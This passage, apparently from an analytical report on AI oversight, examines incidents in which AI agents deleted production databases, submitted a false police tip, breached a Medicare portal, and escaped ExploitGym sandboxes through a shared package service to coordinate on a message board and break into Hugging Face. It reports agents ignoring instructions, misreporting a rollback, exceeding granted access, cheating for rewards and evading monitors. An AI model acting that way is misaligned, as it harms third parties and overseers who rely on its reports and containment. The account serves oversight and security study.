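The models in that review are long obsolete, but newer measurements still show the effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the gap between the best scaffolds and a minimal one on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, possibly because the benchmark was becoming too easy.

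On harder tests, the gap between scaffolds could still be wide in 2026. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and found that the choice changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 points. The most capable Anthropic model in the test gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although the researchers had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives another example from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor to SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

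Public leaderboards tend to show large differences between scaffolds, but they are weaker evidence. In *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold on the SWE-bench leaderboard was 15.6 points. But repeat entries of the same model in the same scaffold also differed by a median of 5.4 points, and the teams did not work under the same conditions.

Controlled comparisons of coding scaffolds have found much smaller differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from chance, and only just. However, one scaffold used about 40 times as much text per solved task as another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three openly available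 models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the task 32%.

These results are good evidence that one competent coding scaffold is often about as good as another. They don't show that a model does as well without a scaffold, because every scaffold in both studies let the model run commands and edit files. The models in the study by Dan and colleagues also solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so a better scaffold could not have helped much.

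A scaffold does not have to be elaborate to work well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench tasks in a minimal scaffold and 77.6% in a full-featured one. Evaluators can therefore get a realistic score without months of engineering, but someone who wants to misuse a model can build an effective scaffold just as easily.

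A model can get the same overall score in two scaffolds while succeeding at different tasks, and the difference can matter for safety. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 reached 82.1% accuracy in two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If one of those 12 had been a dangerous task, an evaluator's conclusion about whether the model could do it might have depended on the scaffold. Model rankings can also change with the scaffold, more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts the agreement between scaffolds' rankings at 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing scientific results and 0.15 for one on web browsing, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the web browsing estimate is very uncertain.

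An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should test the model in the strongest scaffold available, and repeat the test when a clearly better one appears. To find out whether a particular product is safe, it makes more sense to test the model in the scaffold the product uses.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Companies can change a system's instructions at any time after testing it. The company xAI did so with its chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July holiday weekend in 2025 and told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

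xAI apologised and gave a more specific cause. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had changed code that runs before a post reaches Grok. The update unexpectedly added a set of old, withdrawn instructions, and it was active for 16 hours. According to Dataconomy, these told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. On a social network, that means answering a hateful post in a hateful tone.

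xAI said the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Its owner, Elon Musk, gave a different impression in a 12 July post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

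Both accounts can be partly right. The timing suggests that the instructions triggered the behaviour, but a model with different training might have matched the tone of an angry post without praising Hitler. This supports O'Keefe's view that the model and the system around it are both possible places to intervene. xAI's statement shouldn't settle the question alone, because the company had released Grok 4 a few days earlier and had an interest in defending its model.

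Grok 4 soon had related problems. On 15 July, xAI explained in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI again responded by changing the prompts. The problems came from combining a model, a search tool and a public record of the previous week's failure, so testing the model without search could not have revealed them.

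Grok is only partly a case of misplaced oversight. The harm came through the instructions, and people could have foreseen that a bot told to match the tone of posts on X would sometimes write something vile. But there is little public evidence of how much effort xAI had put into testing the model, so it is hard to say that the effort went to the wrong place. It is clearer that xAI lacked a test of the complete text the model receives, repeated whenever a software change alters that text. xAI removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt, which lets outsiders check the official instructions but would not help them spot instructions that other software adds later, as happened on 7 July.

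## Tools and permissions

An agent's scaffold turns its output into commands, form submissions and requests to other computers. The output can therefore do harm before anyone reads it, unlike Grok's posts in July 2025, which did harm because people read them. How much an agent's mistake matters depends heavily on its permissions.

### One mistaken command, three sets of permissions

Suppose the payroll company's March report contains 12 duplicate payslips, and the coding agent decides to delete them before it tests the rounding fix. The command should apply only to the duplicates, but the model leaves out that condition, so it covers all 9,000 payslips in the table. In a chat window this would be a bad suggestion, which the engineer might spot before using it. In an agent, the scaffold runs the command at once, and the result depends on the account:

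- With read-only access, the database rejects the command. The duplicates are still there, and the engineer has to delete them by hand.
- With write access to a test copy, the agent empties the copy. The next report comes out blank, the engineer makes a new copy, and the company loses perhaps ten minutes.
- With write access to the live database, the agent deletes every payslip. If the backup mirrors each change, the payslips disappear from there too, and the company has to rebuild them from bank transfers and old emails.

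The model makes the same mistake each time, so the company could not learn which of these losses to expect by testing the model alone.

An internet connection can also make an AI system's false statements more harmful. If the system invents a sentence in a draft, an editor can remove it, but if the system submits the same sentence through a police tip form, it has filed a false report.

### Two deleted databases

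In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building a program with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which no changes are allowed, and had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first. According to SFist (2025), the agent ignored these instructions and deleted his live database. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work.

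The agent was working in development but had permission to delete production data, the data a live product runs on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". The freeze was an instruction to the model, and evidently no technical control enforced it. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. The company also improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. According to NDTV, Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

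A similar accident happened nine months later at PocketOS, whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* describes how the agent was working in staging, a test environment, when a credential didn't match. In an unrelated file, the agent found an access token (a password for programs) for PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, and used it to delete a storage volume that held live data.

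PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. Two other checks were missing. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's interface let a single request erase a volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. This was a common cause failure, since one deletion removed both the data and the backups. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but it is less clear than in Replit's case what Railway changed afterwards.

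Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026), he described "systemic failures" at two vendors. As their customer, he had a reason to see it that way, and his own company had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. The Verge also advises caution about the details, because some come from the agent's own account of what it did.

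The PocketOS accident is a better example of misplaced oversight than the Replit accident. People could have foreseen the danger by April 2026, because the Replit accident had publicly shown that a coding agent could destroy live data while working on something else. There is little public evidence of how much effort Replit had put into overseeing other parts of its product.

### Anthropic's report on real websites

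On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on other people's websites during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and described the impact as minimal.

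The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Late on 18 July, the model submitted a message claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of a perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

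According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them. The incident was therefore closer to a near miss than to a diverted investigation. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

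The order in which Anthropic conducted its review may be part of the explanation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, where internet access was supposed to be off. It later widened the review to runs in which the models were meant to have internet access, and then to less serious behaviour. Starting with the most dangerous tests was reasonable, but it meant models with ordinary web access got less attention at first.

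In other cases the models did more than fill in a form. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis but could not reach it, so it exploited a flaw in the university's software and ran commands on the server. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning working around a restriction instead of stopping. It considers these cases much less severe than Claude's earlier intrusions into outside systems during contractor-run tests.

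Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says that new software blocked every case in the report when tested on them. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like. The suspension covers only evaluations, whereas the state database case came from internal use. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with stronger containment.

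Rijo points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Conrad Stosz of the oversight lab Transluce, who formerly headed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure and said it showed the need for independent verification.

### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI had a more serious case in June 2026. It had asked an experimental internal model about government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server, according to OpenAI's statement as reproduced in *OpenAI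 promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its later statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

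| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

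OpenAI failed to detect the breach for the first 54 days. It found the breach only because it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team already knew about the breach. OpenAI then sent the notice to an address meant for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Officials were slow too. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

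OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee. OpenAI added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls to block live internet access.

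OpenAI had not given the model an account on the portal, but the model had permission to use the open internet, which put every badly secured website within reach. The model also ran without the full set of safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. This fits the definition of misplaced oversight reasonably well, because OpenAI had protected the models its customers use but ran a less protected one on the same internet. It is less certain that the company could have foreseen this particular breach, but it knew the model could act on live websites, and it could have checked those actions as they happened.

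### Limiting what an agent can reach

Security engineers have long followed a rule called least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. For the rounding fix, the payroll agent needs to read and edit the relevant code and use a test copy of the data. It doesn't need the live database, the backups or the open internet. With these permissions, the faulty delete command delays the work by ten minutes.

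Limiting an agent's access makes it less useful. If the duplicates have to be removed from the live table, the engineer must delete them or arrange more access for the agent. Somebody also has to work out in advance what access a task needs, which is difficult when the point of using an agent is to let it find its own way. Researchers face a similar trade-off in tests. An agent that works from a saved copy of a website cannot send anything to the police, but its score is a less reliable guide to how it would cope with the real web. People at home often have no administrator to set limits for them. Vanlightly recounts that a few days after the Replit accident, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to a man who was only trying it out.

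Separate credentials support least privilege. Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* recommends that each agent have its own identity instead of borrowing a person's, with separate read and write permissions and short-lived credentials. An agent with its own staging account can do less when it finds something unexpected, provided that nobody has left a credential with broader access in a file. However, this approach creates more accounts to manage, and a long job may stop halfway when its credential expires.

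A system can also hide the secret from the model. *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes a feature that lets Claude log in to websites without seeing the passwords. A model can't leak or reuse a password it hasn't seen. But once logged in, it can do whatever the account allows, so the feature wouldn't have protected the payroll company from the delete command.

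A third safeguard is to require human approval before an irreversible action, such as deleting a volume, sending money or submitting a form. The agent remains useful because it can prepare the action, leaving a person only to say yes or no. But people may stop reading what they approve. If each of the payroll engineer's 30 daily requests led to five approval prompts, she would see 150 prompts a day. If one prompt in a thousand was dangerous, she would see a dangerous one about every seven working days. She probably wouldn't read them all carefully.

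The share of dangerous actions that approval stops is roughly

share stopped = share of prompts read × share of dangers recognised when read

If a reviewer reads 30% of approval prompts and recognises 80% of the dangerous actions in those, she stops 24% of the dangerous actions, and the other 76% are recorded as approved. These numbers are invented, but a company can measure its own by occasionally inserting a harmless test prompt that an attentive reviewer should reject.

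Requesting approval less often should raise the first share. If only irreversible actions require approval, the engineer may see two prompts a day and have time for both. The second share depends on the information in the prompt. At PocketOS, someone who thought the volume held only staging data might well have approved a request to delete it. A useful prompt would have stated that the volume held live customer records and their only recent backups.

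Automatic checks can also reduce how much people have to review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access in the company's test environments. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. People then see only the flagged cases, but an action that the classifier misses goes ahead without anyone seeing it.

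Gradient Flow treats most of these controls as overhead for an agent that only reads, whose mistakes do little harm, and whose work someone can correct before anybody acts on it. They become worthwhile once an agent can spend money, change important records or touch regulated data. The Medicare case suggests that even an agent that summarises public statistics belongs in the first group only if it really cannot do more than read.

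### Whether a better model would have stopped

All of these were arguably, in large part, failures of the model. A careful human contractor would have asked before using a powerful token found in an unrelated file, and would not have broken into a government server after failing to find a statistic. Lemkin's agent ignored clear instructions, and OpenAI says it had not authorised its model's actions.

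Models are also becoming less dangerous in this respect. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic system card describe a test of destructive actions in coding work. In one version, the evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's output, which probably makes the test harsher than ordinary use. Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident, acted destructively in 40–48% of cases, while the newer Mythos Preview did so about half as often, in 18–25%.

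Permissions still matter a good deal. According to the same notes, Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. If the payroll company's 6,000 daily requests each took 50 outputs, that ceiling would allow up to 30 circumventions a day. Most might be trivial, but the company couldn't know in advance which account a serious one would involve. Mythos Preview is also the model that ran commands on the university's server. A less capable model might have failed to find the flaw and given up, so a model can become more careful on average and still do more damage when it isn't careful. Anthropic acknowledges that training alone isn't enough, at least in the short term.

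How far the model or its permissions were at fault differs from case to case. At Replit and PocketOS, either a model that stopped to ask or an account that couldn't touch live data would probably have worked. Restricting the account was possible at the time and didn't depend on predicting the model's behaviour. In Philadelphia the model broke no explicit rule, and Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content. Better judgment would have helped, but so would a browser tool that couldn't submit forms. The Medicare breach is the strongest case for blaming the model, because the model forced its way into a system that nobody had given it access to.

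Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal that morning, it had tried to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The institute's access controls prevented a breach. The same agent, working on the same question, got into Services Australia's server because that server had a vulnerability. OpenAI had no control over how well either agency protected its website, but it did control whether an experimental model could connect to them.

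## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This intrusion led OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, and it had tested the sandboxes used for those measurements. But the sandboxes all depended on one shared service, and OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning while they worked.

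### The test and its sandboxes

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers also use, and a research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

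OpenAI ran both models without the classifiers that stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking. This was reasonable because a model that refuses to hack gets a low score whatever its ability, and OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do before deciding what safeguards a release would need. The sandboxes were supposed to contain the risk instead. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "a highly isolated environment", and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company had tested and validated them.

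The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they needed software packages, the ready-made components that programmers build on. OpenAI therefore ran a package service (a product called Artifactory) inside its research network. The service fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the agents, many of which used the same login. OpenAI had chosen this arrangement partly for safety, so that no sandbox had to connect to the internet itself.

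### From the first note to the disclosure

The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and began using the service as a message board to post their own.

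The main dates, from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service; around this time an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
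| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes the service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online and restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in public and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
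| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. The alert on 19 July concerned a different attack, in which agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some of those agents ran on another unreleased model. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. So Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI learned of its part in it only because agents had attacked OpenAI as well. *OpenAI offers straight laced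 postmortem* points out that the public knows very little about the attack on OpenAI.

### How large the intrusion was

Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more likely to join in, because they also depend on how many agents ran on each.

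The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single server to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models and datasets.

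None of this would have raised the agents' scores. Many had already obtained their flags by cheating, but they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a second check on how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's first statement had said they were after the solutions.

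METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the researchers and could remove non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable. The counts are therefore estimates, but outside researchers made them from raw records. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI.

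### Safeguards that customers had and the test did not

Besides the classifiers, OpenAI's products have a system prompt with instructions for agents to stay within bounds, and in the coding agent Codex a second model can review risky actions before they run. Neither safeguard applied to the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI also had monitors that checked an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to bypass security. These monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

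The reason for switching off the classifiers doesn't apply to all of these safeguards. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking, but a monitor that reads along and alerts a person wouldn't affect the score, and would mainly have required computing power and staff time. A system prompt is a less clear case, since an instruction to be careful could also make an agent less likely to attempt the hacking it is supposed to do. A developer preparing such a test could review its safeguards one at a time and switch off only those that would distort the result.

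The research model needed closer monitoring than the product did, because it was persistent, skilled at hacking and unfinished. Customers could not misuse it before its release, but that was not a good reason to guard it less. In July the agents did the damage without any customer's involvement, as the experimental model in the Medicare case had done a month earlier.

Meanwhile, safeguards on production models hindered Hugging Face's own investigation. It first sent its records of the attack to leading commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams wider access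 to its models.

### One package service for thousands of agents

OpenAI's sandboxes were meant to isolate agents from the internet and from one another. But agents in separate sandboxes could write to the package service and read what others had written there. Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

The payroll company could make the same mistake. Suppose it runs 50 agents in separate sandboxes and has a security firm test each sandbox for a way out. Every sandbox could pass, and the agents could still work together if they can all leave files on one server. If that server can also reach the internet, a single flaw in it gives all 50 agents a way out. A tester who put one agent in one sandbox would never see the agents cooperate. To find the problem, the company would have to list everything its sandboxes share and test several agents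 at once.

Sharing discoveries on the message board made the agents more capable. Normally, an agent's discoveries are lost when it runs out of time, but a discovery one agent made on 10 July was available to hundreds of others the next day. Some agents even ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with a very long run. OpenAI's benchmark was meant to measure agents working alone, so even an accurate score would have understated what the agents could do together.

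In July, OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the service and fixed the flaw the company had found. They removed the shared login, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. Replacing the service also erased the message board. But other faults remained, as they had after AECL's work on the Therac-25's switches. The new service still took requests from agents in separate sandboxes and fetched material from the internet. Less than two days after it went online, agents reached the internet through it again.

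After the intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment. Removing it is more dependable than repairing it again, because nobody has to find every flaw in the service first. But agents still need packages, and whatever supplies them could become the next shared service.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%, so the two rates compare as follows:

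(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned on the board as one that some model had solved. Longer runs may explain part of the difference. OpenAI found that the longer agents reasoned, the more likely they were to use the board, and an agent that can't finish its task keeps reasoning until its budget runs out. The lesson for developers is much the same either way, because a persistent agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for another way and plenty of time to find one.

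Many of the tasks that OpenAI's models had failed to solve were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended vulnerability. If the same share holds for tasks, that would be about 270 to 360 of them, more than the 198 that were unsolved. The difference may be because OpenAI's scoring accepted any correct flag, however the agent had obtained it.

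Agents in the test had no way to report that a task seemed broken and then stop without failing. OpenAI could have left out the 198 tasks, but the hardest tasks are the ones that show when a new model has become more capable. An accepted way to stop would have let OpenAI keep them and given the agents less reason to look elsewhere.

### Warnings that did not reach the people deciding

OpenAI's staff had seen the essential facts more than six weeks before the intrusion. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the alert of 27 June then led responders to agents using the board to move through the network. The responders decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

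That decision is easier to understand given that the alert was about agents scanning a network during a hacking test, when activity that looks like an attack is expected. The target of the activity, rather than its type, could separate misconduct from proper work. A rule that stopped the run whenever an agent acted against anything other than the assigned program would have ended this one two weeks before the intrusion.

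On 5 July the leaders in charge of the response still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They saw a compromised piece of software, had it repaired, and allowed the tests to restart. If they had known what the team saw in May, they would have had good reason to ask why agents in separate sandboxes were in contact at all. As at Three Mile Island, people inside the organisation had noticed the relevant sequence of events, but their warning did not change what the people making the decisions did.

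These warnings make the incident a stronger case of misplaced oversight than Replit, PocketOS or the Medicare breach. OpenAI had put serious work into the capability test and the sandboxes, but the harm came through a shared service during runs that its reasoning monitors did not cover. Nobody could have predicted the particular software flaws, but the pathway was foreseeable at the time because agents had already used the package service to reach the internet in May and OpenAI's staff had noticed. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) similarly objects to describing the agents as "going rogue", because the phrase obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

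### OpenAI's retrospective tests

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that using the scaffold and system prompt from its products could reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100. Gringras had already found that a scaffold's instructions can substantially change a model's answers. In OpenAI's test, the scaffold and system prompt affected actions that could harm other companies.

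OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It writes that the tendency "can drop" by this much, so the figure may be closer to the best result than the average, and it gives the ratio without the underlying rates. If 1,000 agents would have compromised infrastructure in the research scaffold, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10. In July a single agent's discovery was enough to prompt hundreds of others to act, so 10 might have been enough as long as the message board was available. The result is good evidence that the missing scaffold and prompt mattered, but weaker evidence that they would have prevented the intrusion.

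OpenAI also ran its action-reviewing model on a sample of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI's production classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as well, but this result is less informative because the assigned work was itself hacking. A classifier that flags the whole test can't show when an agent has moved from its assigned target to another company.

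OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began early on 11 July, so the alert would probably have come before any agent shared the Hugging Face credentials.

However, OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The version it was using elsewhere in July might have done worse, and a future incident may not look like this one. A monitor could also share blind spots with the model it watches, so both would fail together. An alarm only helps if somebody acts on it, and the tests continued even though the alert of 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' notice.

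### What the training had rewarded

The gaps in the test environment explain how the agents got out better than they explain why the agents tried. OpenAI's own investigation points to the model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It exploited a weakness in the test setup to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. In the same analysis, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

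In early August, Willison (2026) wrote that the start of the behaviour in a training run was probably the key to what went wrong. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies (ones that go against their developers' intentions) to solve hard tasks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted in the newsletter thezvi).

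The agents' behaviour on the message board supports this reading. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. A few declined, including one whose reasoning reads "clearly unethical. We won't." The agents on the board were unrepresentative, though, because they had mostly found it by looking for ways to cheat. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

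So the model was also a right place to look. OpenAI had been testing it with ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can hack but not what it will do to people outside the test when it gets stuck. OpenAI built a test for that only afterwards. This fits O'Keefe's argument that changing the model is sometimes the best way to make a system safer.

The model's faults are hard to separate from those of its environment because OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. A weakness in the environment let agents succeed by misbehaving, and the reward for success then taught the model to misbehave. Closing the route in May might therefore have produced a better-behaved model as well as a safer sandbox. However, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security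 controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, locked away the research model's weights and, on 25 July, ended all training and use of that model and others derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

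For the test environment, OpenAI now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk work, with separate network controls for the sandbox and the wider cluster. High-risk agents may not have internet access, even indirectly through another service, which is how the agents got out in July. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share, and using its own models to keep testing the barriers.

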